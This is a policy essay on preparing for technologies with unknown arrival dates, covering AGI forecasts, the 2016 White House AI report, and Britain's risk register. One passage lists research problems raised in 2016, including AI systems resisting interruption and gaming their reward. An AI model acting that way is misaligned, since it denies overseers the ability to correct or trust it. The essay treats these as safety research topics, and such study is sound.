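# Preparing policy for technologies whose arrival date is unknown

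## What it means to prepare for a technology with no arrival date

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a technology long before anyone knows when it will work, or whether it ever will. Preparing takes money, staff and political attention now, while the benefit depends on when the technology arrives. Suppose an official has £10 million a year to divide between a present harm, such as online fraud, and a technology that might arrive in 3 years or in 50. Spending on the fraud team produces results the official can count by next spring. Preparing for the technology might be the most useful work the department ever does, or it might produce a report on a machine very different from the one that eventually gets built.

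Giving nearly all of it to the fraud team is the obvious choice and may be right. Whether it is depends on how wide the range of possible arrival dates is, how long preparation would take, how much notice the official will get, and what the official could learn by waiting.

### Dates, lead times and warnings

A timeline is an estimate of when a technology will reach a stated level. A fusion reactor that yields net energy for a few seconds has a very different timeline from one that sells electricity. The estimate is most useful as a probability distribution. Suppose an adviser gives the official's technology a 20 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, 50 percent within 25 and 80 percent within 50. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that it arrives later or never.

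In conversation, a forecast of when a technology will arrive may be shortened to its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Suppose the median is 25 years away, preparation takes 10 years, and the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of arrival within those 10 years. An official who starts in year 15, to finish by the median date, has even odds of finishing too late. Starting today cuts that risk to 20 percent. Another technology with the same median may call for the opposite decision. If almost all of its probability lies between years 20 and 30, the official can wait 10 years at little risk.

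A single date also doesn't show whether it is a forecaster's most likely year or their median. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, took its title from one author's most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that this author's median had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later medians. When newspapers later reported that the forecast had slipped, they were comparing an old most likely year with a new median, a mistake that *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects. AI forecasts also span wide ranges, and they change. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" in surveys of AI researchers jumped from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

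Lead time is the time from starting a preparation until it works. Hiring a few specialists takes months, but training enough inspectors to staff a new regulator can take a decade. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign that a technology is coming and its arrival. A new drug in clinical trials gives a health service years of warning, while a technique that its inventors keep secret may give none.

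Whether it is safe to wait for the sign comes down to a simple inequality. Call the warning time W, the lead time L, and the time a government takes to believe the sign and act on it D. Waiting works only if

W ≥ D + L.

If a warning sign appears six years before a technology arrives, ministers debate their response for two years, and preparation takes five, the country will be ready a year late. People who compare only the warning time (W) with the preparation time (L) tend to overlook the time spent debating.

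### Deep uncertainty, option value and the Collingridge dilemma

The adviser relies on percentages that often nobody can supply, at least not in a form that other experts accept. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. People planning for AI face this problem, unlike insurers pricing house fires, who can calculate frequencies from past fires. The OECD, the association of mostly rich countries, has published AI scenarios to 2030 that range from a plateau to acceleration. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD attaches no probabilities to these scenarios and considers the evidence too thin to rule any out.

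*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, sets out the usual advice for such cases, which is to look for policies that do tolerably well across many futures instead of the best policy for one forecast. That is sensible, but it leaves open how many futures to consider. Assigning probabilities to those futures can also mislead. The British finance ministry's appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), recommends a method for valuing flexibility but warns that the probabilities this method needs can introduce "spurious accuracy".

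Economists use the term option value for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* traces one version of the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and to Claude Henry, all writing in 1974, and illustrates it with a forest that its owner can preserve or turn into farmland. Farming has a known return, while the value of the forest's species will become clear only later. If the owner waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320 units, compared with 140 for farming it at that point. If the forest proves ordinary, preserving it yields 60 and farming it yields 140. An owner who had permanently committed to preservation would get only 60 from an ordinary forest, and one who had cleared the land at once could not get the 320 from a valuable one.

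The example favours waiting because the owner learns something and loses nothing irreplaceable in the meantime. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing when it will not reduce uncertainty. Delay can also do lasting damage. Money spent early on controlling climate change cannot be recovered, but the warming that occurs while governments study the problem cannot be reversed either. When preparation has a long lead time, delay also closes off options, though its advocates sometimes write as if it kept them all open. An official who declines to start a ten-year preparation today cannot have it ready in ten years.

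The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are visible, the technology is hard to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes a passage from his book saying that by then "control has become costly and slow". For example, nobody in 1900 knew enough about smog to write an exhaust standard for cars, and by the time the smog was obvious, whole cities had grown up around driving.

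Collingridge's remedy gets less attention than his dilemma. As Genus and Stirling describe it, he wanted decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to reverse, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure. That advice applies to preparations as much as to technologies, because a large programme built for one imagined future can be as hard to reverse as the technology it was meant to guard against.

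### Explaining neglect and defending it

Distant contingencies are possible events that most informed people place decades away, or whose date nobody can state with confidence. People who discuss them often conflate the descriptive claim that such events get less preparation than present problems with the normative claim that they should get less. Evidence for the descriptive claim does not by itself support the normative one.

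Some neglect follows from a reasoned rule. When British departments appraise short-term proposals, they discount future benefits by 3.5 percent a year in real terms, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*. At that rate, a benefit twenty years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. The rate is open to dispute, but somebody chose it and published it. Other neglect has no such defence. HM Treasury also cautions that the ranges appraisers normally report often miss rare and extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic. A department that spends nothing on such an outcome because its spreadsheet left it out never considered whether the outcome mattered. Its spending may still be right, so showing that a department was short-sighted doesn't settle whether it should have spent its money differently.

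The labels "near-term" and "long-term" add to the confusion in AI policy. Writers usually use "near-term" for issues such as biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, and "long-term" for the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the labels combine four different questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The same system can easily fit both labels. An algorithm already in use, for example, could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, which makes it near-term by capability and long-term by effect.

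People also prioritize present problems for reasons that have little to do with arrival dates. Some believe we have special obligations to people alive today or to the worst off, and some think today's harms are as serious as any future ones. Neither view would change if AGI were due next year. Even disputes that seem to be about dates may be about something else. In an example from Prunkl and Whittlestone, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. On this reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the risks of superhuman AI is important and feasible now.

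### The near-term argument

One serious argument for neglect, however, does depend on timing. It is worth stating in full because its defenders often give only one part of it.

1. The further off a technology is, the less anyone knows about what would help.
2. Money and people kept for later will be better used.
3. Work on present problems builds most of what the distant problem will need.
4. There will be enough warning to act.

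Conclusion: governments may neglect distant contingencies now.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave a well-known version of the premise about knowledge when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot there, he argued, so how could anyone work on the problem productively? The comparison has some force, but people can understand a harm without understanding the machine that causes it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that revisits Collingridge's dilemma after forty years of environmental regulation, argues that many new technologies do their damage through familiar channels, such as combustion fumes or toxic waste, which regulators already understand. The article is less optimistic about risks that depend on how people and politics respond to an invention, and about capabilities that are broad and weakly defined.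 Advanced AI looks more like those, so Ng's point applies better to AI than to a new kind of engine.

Keeping resources for later makes sense because invested money grows and later staff will be able to study the actual technology. Robin Hanson and Toby Ord have each compared starting now with waiting in more formal terms. But money saved for year 20 buys no preparation if the technology arrives in year 5. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that most people should concentrate on early arrival, because fewer people are working on it and a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. This is a judgement about where effort counts most, so it can hold even if late arrival is more likely.

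Some present policy work will surely carry over to later technology. Xavier proposes that public bodies monitor AI capabilities, report incidents and revise their controls on a fixed cycle, a scheme designed to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. Officials would learn from today's systems and keep following the same routine as the technology changes. But the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* observes that work on current problems tends to follow scandals, such as racial bias in parole algorithms, and that fixing problems afterwards becomes less feasible as AI is used in more important settings. It suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where present trends still offer some guidance and little is fixed yet. That window could be too late if the technology arrives in 3 years, or much too early if it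 takes 50.

For decades, Australia planned its defence on the assumption that it would have warning of a major attack. *Deterrence through denial* (2021), by the former senior defence officials Dibb and Brabin-Smith, describes a small "core force" that the government meant to expand once intelligence showed the outlook worsening. The government assumed ten years' warning because of how long an adversary would need to prepare. No country in the region had the ships and aircraft for a major assault, none could acquire them in secret, and learning to use them would take many more years.

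In 2016 an Australian government white paper implied that no major attack was likely for twenty years. Four years later the Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* dropped even the assumption of ten years' warning, citing growing regional forces and how quickly they could be deployed. The Lowy Institute noted at the time that Britain had made a similar assumption between the wars, when its Ten Year Rule held that no great war would come within a decade. That rule quietly lapsed in 1933. Australia had not been invaded, yet its confidence in a long warning disappeared in less time than the warning was supposed to last. That should worry anyone who relies on a long warning for a new technology. A technology that needs mines, factories and thousands of trained workers gives the kind of notice Australia counted on, but one that needs mainly a good idea may not.

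Advance notice also doesn't help people who ignore it. Dibb and Brabin-Smith cite the strategist Richard Betts, who argues that surprise attacks succeed mainly because leaders disbelieve their intelligence or hesitate to act on it, sometimes for the good reason that mobilising could make a crisis worse. D in the inequality above represents this hesitation.

The four premises are not equally important. If no timely warning comes, it matters little that the money would have been better spent later. The argument also begins by saying that we know little about the distant technology, yet we would need to know a fair amount about it to be confident that warning will come or that work on fraud and biased algorithms will carry over. A defender can answer that rough knowledge is enough, as it was for Australian planners who knew how long it takes to build a navy without knowing who might build one.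 Whether it is enough for a given technology is an empirical question, and the cases that follow each test one or more of the premises. For instance, the rules for deep-sea mining bear on how much anyone can usefully decide decades ahead, and the replacement of vulnerable encryption bears on whether a warning would leave time to act.

### Preparing is not the same as regulating

Much of the resistance to early preparation is resistance to early regulation, but the two are different. Preparing means building capacity, funding research and securing legal powers, whereas regulating in advance means setting binding rules for a technology before it exists. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can hire engineers, open an office and pass an enabling statute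 without yet prohibiting anything.

Collingridge argued that early on, nobody knows enough to justify controlling a technology's development. This problem applies mainly to rules. Paying a laboratory to measure what a new system can do requires much less knowledge than banning the system, and it produces some of the knowledge that a later rule would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the current version of the problem an "evidence dilemma". As Xavier summarises it, early action may entrench weak measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier's answer includes controls that officials write in advance but that take effect only when a specified capability or pattern of incidents appears.

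Legal powers fall close to the line between preparing for a technology and regulating it. A statute that lets a minister order safety tests on a future type of reactor is preparation, whereas one that lists the tests is regulation and may require the wrong ones for thirty years. Even the open-ended statute can put off investors, who have to guess how a future minister will use it, and the office that administers it will compete with the fraud team for the same few engineers.

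## The 2016 White House report that set general AI aside

People usually make the near-term argument in passing, in an interview or on a panel, but the Obama administration published a version of it in an October 2016 report on federal AI policy. Enough has happened since then to check the reasoning.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) took about five months to produce. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Twenty of those agencies, from the CIA to the Social Security Administration, had seats on the subcommittee that wrote the report. Between May and July, the White House science office held five public workshops with universities and other partners on law, social uses of AI, emerging topics, safety and economics. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a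 request for written comments drew 161 responses.

General AI came up at the first workshop, mostly as something to leave for later. Conn (2016) reports in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that Oren Etzioni opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI and that current work should focus on issues like jobs and privacy. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who worked on AI ethics at the company Lucid, told Conn that making today's machine decisions transparent would also help people understand later systems. The Council's report relied on both ideas, that there was time and that work on current systems would help with later ones.

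### How the Council reasoned

What the Council called general AI is much the same thing as AGI. Its argument about policy fits in one paragraph and runs roughly like this:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are justified.
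3. The best way to build capacity for the distant risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already poses, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

Conclusion: concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

For the first step, the Council relied on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts and on the field's poor record of prediction. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence in the next 20 years, which means before late 2036.

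The second step matters more, because if the right policies are the same either way, the Council could be badly wrong about the date with little harm. Claiming that the policies are the same is bolder than the usual claim that work on present problems produces most of what will be needed for the distant one.

Three of the Council's 23 recommendations were about watching for progress toward general AI. The subcommittee was to report regularly to senior officials on AI milestones, the government was to monitor progress in other countries, and companies were to tell the government when a milestone looked close. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three things to look for. The first was a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person, and the second was a single method that could handle jobs which then needed several. The third was "transfer learning", in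 which, for example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish could use that knowledge to write poetry in Russian.

The report cited evidence that was hard to reconcile with its confidence. In a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, half the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. It is hard to hold that view and also think arrival before 2036 very unlikely, unless one thinks arrival between 2036 and 2040 is quite likely. The Council had grounds for calling the survey's predictions highly uncertain, since a review cited in a footnote found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. But the same doubt applies to the Council's own forecast that general AI would not arrive within 20 years. Its best defence is that the famous errors in AI forecasting had mostly been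 too optimistic, which justifies a later median estimate but does much less to justify near-certainty.

Barack Obama made a similar case in an interview with *Wired*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, quoted him in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, its post about the report. Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show when general AI was approaching. If it was three or five decades off, though, he thought later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". The near-term argument relies on this kind of warning, but later generations would also need time to act on it.

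### What the respondents asked for

The 161 responses show how far apart views were, but they are a poor guide to how common each view was because they came from whoever chose to write in. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". Hagemann argued that because nobody could quantify a risk from runaway AI, officials should not talk as if one were known to exist.

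Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Smith still wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider whether some automated decisions happen too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise.

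Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered four research topics that people could start on at once:

- how to supervise a system when human feedback becomes scarce
- how to keep a system from resisting interruption
- how to stop it from gaming its reward
- how to infer what people want when they aren't perfectly rational

MIRI's Nate Soares explained that the worry was about machines pursuing their programmed goals too well, and had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling. He asked for technical research and, in the long run, incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race.

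Soares also recommended against broad regulation, which put MIRI in agreement with most of the other respondents. MIRI later called the report "very promising" and its recommendations about AGI reasonable. This is evidence for the Council's second step, because it shows that in 2016 people who feared superintelligence and people who thought it was a topic only for idle debate could accept much of the same policy list. It may also show how little was on the list. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) observed that the White House had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators.

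### The forecasts ten years later

Checking the Council's first step against later surveys gives an odd result, because the forecast date moves back. The most recent large survey in RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, has a median of 2047, seven years later than Müller and Bostrom's Obama-era survey. The date is later because the question was different, not because researchers had become more cautious. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, while the later survey asked about machines that outperform people at every task. Wording had a large effect even within the later survey, whose median was 2116 when it asked about the full automation of labour.

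The 2047 figure also predates three years of progress. The paper came out in October 2025, but the researchers answered in 2023.

Forecasts that are updated more often have changed much more. On Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when there will be enough computing power, gave a median around 2050 in 2020, and versions that use newer data centre on about 2030. RAND's reviewers think the agreement between methods makes the forecasts more credible. I would give that agreement somewhat less weight, since forecasters read one another and react to the same new models.

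Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the same shift in an April 2025 essay in *Rising Tide*, whose title says that "long" timelines have become "crazy short" (Toner, 2025). In the opening, reproduced in the forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Holdren and Smith's letter used the same 20-year window. Before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant a real chance of advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced within about 30 years. One reader of the thread objected that timelines had shortened only in tech circles, recalling that two months earlier a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether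 AI might soon replace them.

By November 2026, predictions of when general AI would arrive varied widely, but most were for the near future. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he hosted a debate between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than even odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 percent. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence as soon as 2027.

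Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. *Broad Timelines* had earlier cited Erdil as an example of someone with long timelines, giving his median of 2045 for the automation of remote work alone. So a leading sceptic of fast progress now gives the same year as the survey that the Council cited and then discounted in 2016, when 2040 was 24 years away instead of 14.

Holdren and Smith's forecast runs until 2036. It may well hold until then if Erdil is right, but it will be wrong by 2030 if Patel is. Either way, nobody knew enough in 2016 to say "very unlikely".

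### Whether the policies were the same

The Council's second step could mean only that some set of policies would serve the country well whether or not the fears are justified. It could also mean, more strongly, that officials who think mainly about present problems will find those policies. The Council needed the stronger claim because it wanted present problems to drive policy.

On testing, for example, the Council recommended that federal agencies verify any AI system they use to make important decisions about individuals, such as software that scores defendants for risk. It did not propose an office to test the most capable models that companies build. Such an office would have helped with present problems too, so the weak reading holds. But biased sentencing software led officials to think about what agencies buy, and did not prompt them to consider testing a company's newest model for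 dangerous abilities.

The Council treated incident reporting similarly. It noticed that airlines shared safety data across the industry while carmakers had no comparable system, and it asked the Department of Transportation to work on data sharing. None of the 23 recommendations extended the idea to AI developers in general.

The Council's position is harder to defend when it comes to securing model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Council did ask agencies to make AI systems secure against intelligent adversaries, and a generous reading of that request could include preventing theft. But the theft of a model that can help design weapons is a national security problem, not just a commercial loss like the theft of a photo-labelling program. How much a government should spend on preventing theft depends on how capable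 it expects models to become, so the two sets of policies differ here.

Governments took all this up quickly once they were worried. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year Britain had set up an institute to test advanced models, and President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and describe how they protected their models' weights. Executive orders can be issued and revoked quickly, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) still proposed that Washington build the capacity to test models independently, set up ways for developers to report incidents, and define signposts for advanced AI. The Council had recommended something close to the last of these in 2016.

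The signs had been fairly easy to see. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 leading systems handled text, audio, images and video, and some produced several of these from a single model. Language models could translate and write verse in many languages without separate training for each. That covers two of the three milestones from the workshops, leaving only the household robot. Erdil predicts that in 2027 robots will be able to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Obama was right that people would see something coming, but they were slow to decide what to do about it.

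The Council's judgment can be defended on the grounds that it covered the "near-to-medium term". No AI model in 2016 was worth stealing, and when testing became urgent, Britain set up an institute for it within a year. If an office with a few dozen staff can be created that quickly, waiting to create one did little harm. This defense is weaker for work that takes longer, such as training enough specialists or working out how to test for abilities nobody has seen before, and nobody can know what an earlier start would have achieved.

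The Council's research policy raises a different difficulty. Its thirteenth recommendation was to prioritise basic and long-term AI research, and it quoted the White House economist Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Faster progress is good if the fears about superintelligence are unjustified, but if they are justified, it also leaves less time to prepare. On safety, the Council asked professionals to work together towards a mature field of safety engineering, but it attached no money to that recommendation and left research spending to a companion plan. Bostrom and the AAAI had both wanted more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sorts policies by how much they depend on timelines, which is useful only if the Council's second step is at least partly wrong.

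The administration did promptly carry out a recommendation about jobs. The White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) that December, a month before Obama left office.

### Why think tanks took up AGI

In 2016 the Niskanen Center treated AGI as a distraction from serious policy. Ten years later several established institutions were publishing on it. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to draw concrete strategies from polarised arguments about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The Federation of American Scientists held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol in September 2025 and published its report in January 2026. That August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specialises in defence, published a study of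 how AGI could affect rivalry between the United States and China.

The Council had used doubt about when AGI would arrive as a reason to keep it out of current policy. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and considers what Washington should do. Participants at the Federation's forum went further and argued that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. They wanted "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful across many possible futures. Their argument uses the weak reading of the Council's second step as a reason to pay attention to AGI.

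The most obvious explanation for the change is that people now expect general AI sooner. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that she now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues quote the remark as a sign that AGI had reached the centre of political debate. They consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AGI, possibly earlier, and mainly recommend that von der Leyen commission a report on preparedness.

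Funding is another possible explanation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, paid for the Federation's forum and report. RAND's AI centre is funded partly by philanthropic gifts and grants, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. These disclosures don't show whether the work would have happened without that money. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and sent its own response to the White House in 2016, so its concern about AGI was not new. More people may have come to share that concern after the forecasts changed.

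Officials also showed interest in the work. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined about 80 people from government, industry and research at the Federation's forum. CNAS called its study timely because the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

This evidence is thin, consisting of a few reports, a few funding statements and a guest list. Funding, official interest and forecasts of AGI's arrival also all changed during the same few years. Shorter forecasts probably had the largest effect, since they would also explain why donors and politicians became interested. Separating the three would require counting AGI publications across many think tanks year by year and checking whether grants or forecasts changed first.

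### Critics of the new attention

Some critics think the attention has gone much too far. Cole Donovan once worked in the White House science office, which ran the 2016 workshops. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares talk of superintelligence to decades of promises about fusion, except that with fusion people at least know how to measure success. Donovan fears that if superintelligence fails to appear, clean energy, education and climate monitoring will already have lost money to it. Donovan also called the models bad at maths in December 2025, when they had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The worry about resources doesn't depend on that claim, but it applies mostly to the vast sums spent on *building* AI, and much less to the cost of a testing office or a planning exercise.

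The security scholar Jon Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) argues that AI companies and defence contractors both gain from exaggerating what is coming, and that computers cannot supply the judgement that military decisions depend on. The point about incentives is a good one, but it fits the Federation's report poorly because the funder was a campaign group with no AI to sell, although campaign groups have their own reasons to want attention.

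By late 2026 much of the sceptical argument was about speed. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that AI was not about to improve itself explosively, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended treating AI as a "normal technology" unless something like that happens. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that the explosion was the right thing to argue about. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separated the direction in which AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go, and accepted the direction in the title. Few of these writers would dismiss the subject as merely a topic for debate.

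Lindsay's list of neglected problems includes officers who trust automated systems too much and governments that go to war expecting AI to win it. A public office that tested what these systems can do would help with both, even if Lindsay is right and AGI never comes.

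## Britain's risk register and the limits of its time horizon

In 2016 the White House argued for leaving general AI until later. Britain's process for assessing national risks can have the same result without anyone making that argument. Officials compile the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of the most serious emergencies the country could face, and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the committee behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the assessment was "the starting point for all our preparedness activity". Anyone worried about a risk that the assessment leaves out has to find money and staff for it some other way.

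### How officials choose and score risks

Each risk's lead department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst version of the event that officials find plausible after discarding very unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Using a bad case for every risk stops officials from comparing a terrible flood with a mild heatwave.

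The department then gives the scenario two scores. For impact, it rates the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and combines the ratings. For likelihood, it estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
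| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5, or "catastrophic", for impact. Officials plot the two scores on a grid and use it to decide which risks probably need their own plan and which they can cover with general plans for common consequences, such as power cuts or mass casualties. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords that averaging the impact ratings produced a number with little meaning because it hides how the harm differs across dimensions.

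Before any of this, officials decide which risks to consider. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they exclude emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Both figures match government guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. Under that guidance, a risk needed a "credible possibility" of occurring within two years, which generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead show that someone had the intent and the capability and that Britain was vulnerable. (The guidance also gives the floor as 0.00001 percent, which is a slip. One in 100,000 is 0.001 percent.)

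Mengesha and colleagues describe the older rules correctly, but their two-year figure is now out of date for many risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* shows that by the 2022 assessment, departments were judging accidents and natural hazards over five years and only malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, over two. These periods still apply in 2026. The public guide's account of the method doesn't mention the 1 in 100,000 floor, and its lowest band covers everything under 0.2 percent.

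### A severe risk ten years away

Suppose scientists agree that a new technology cannot work for another ten years, and that when it arrives there will be a 40 percent chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people. Suppose also that a flood has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 40,000 from the technology once it arrives, and about 10 from the flood over the next ten years.

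A flood with a 4.9 percent chance of happening within five years gets a likelihood score of 3 and a place on the risk register's grid. If a technology has zero chance of arriving in that period, nobody writes a scenario for it and no department has to plan for it.

Officials repeat the assessment, so the technology would appear in it eventually. With a five-year horizon it appears in year 5, and with a two-year horizon in year 8. For anyone who relies on the assessment to decide when to start preparing, the horizon therefore serves as the warning time (W) in the inequality W ≥ D + L. If ministers take a year to agree on a preparation (D) and it needs seven years to work (L), they need eight years of warning. A five-year horizon gives them only five, so the risk enters the table too late for that preparation to work in time.

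Hargreaves defended the short horizon by arguing that officials can say more about a risk over a shorter period. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the same committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Both can be right, because Hargreaves was describing how far ahead officials can forecast, which has no fixed relation to how long a preparation takes. The government gives malicious risks the shorter horizon because they change faster. That is a good reason to reassess them often, but training specialists still takes just as long. The astronomer Martin Rees, who sat on the committee, argued in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that two-year likelihoods are not enough for threats that grow every year, such as engineered pandemics.

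A longer view can supplement the short one. Canadian officials rate hazards over the next five years and also estimate how each risk will change over 30 years, which Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* calls a "Future Lens".

The example above also assumes that everyone knows the date. The horizon matters less when nobody does. The official's technology from the start of this report has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 10 years. If that chance is spread evenly, the technology has about a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next five years. Even if only one arrival in ten led to disaster, the chance of disaster would be about 1 percent, a thousand times the old annual floor. A distant risk with a wide range of possible dates should therefore pass the likelihood test easily.

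A different rule could still keep such a risk off the register. Under guidance that the Inquiry published, officials set a risk aside "under review" if there is not enough evidence to assess it, which closely describes deep uncertainty. Hilton drew on twelve interviews with civil servants in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* and told the Lords that the assessment did too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The committee noted that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Each column of the grid represents a likelihood about five times that of the one before, so an error of that size moves a risk by one or two columns.

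### Preparing for influenza and getting COVID-19

None of these rules excluded pandemics. Influenza was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020, and in 2019 an international index ranked Britain second in the world for health security.

According to the House of Lords committee, the 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other new infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses. Both scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood over the next five years. For influenza, officials planned for up to half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. For the other diseases, they expected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. They were right that a new disease was fairly likely, but they badly underestimated how much harm it could do. By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths caused by COVID-19, more than 1,600 times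 the 100 they had expected at most.

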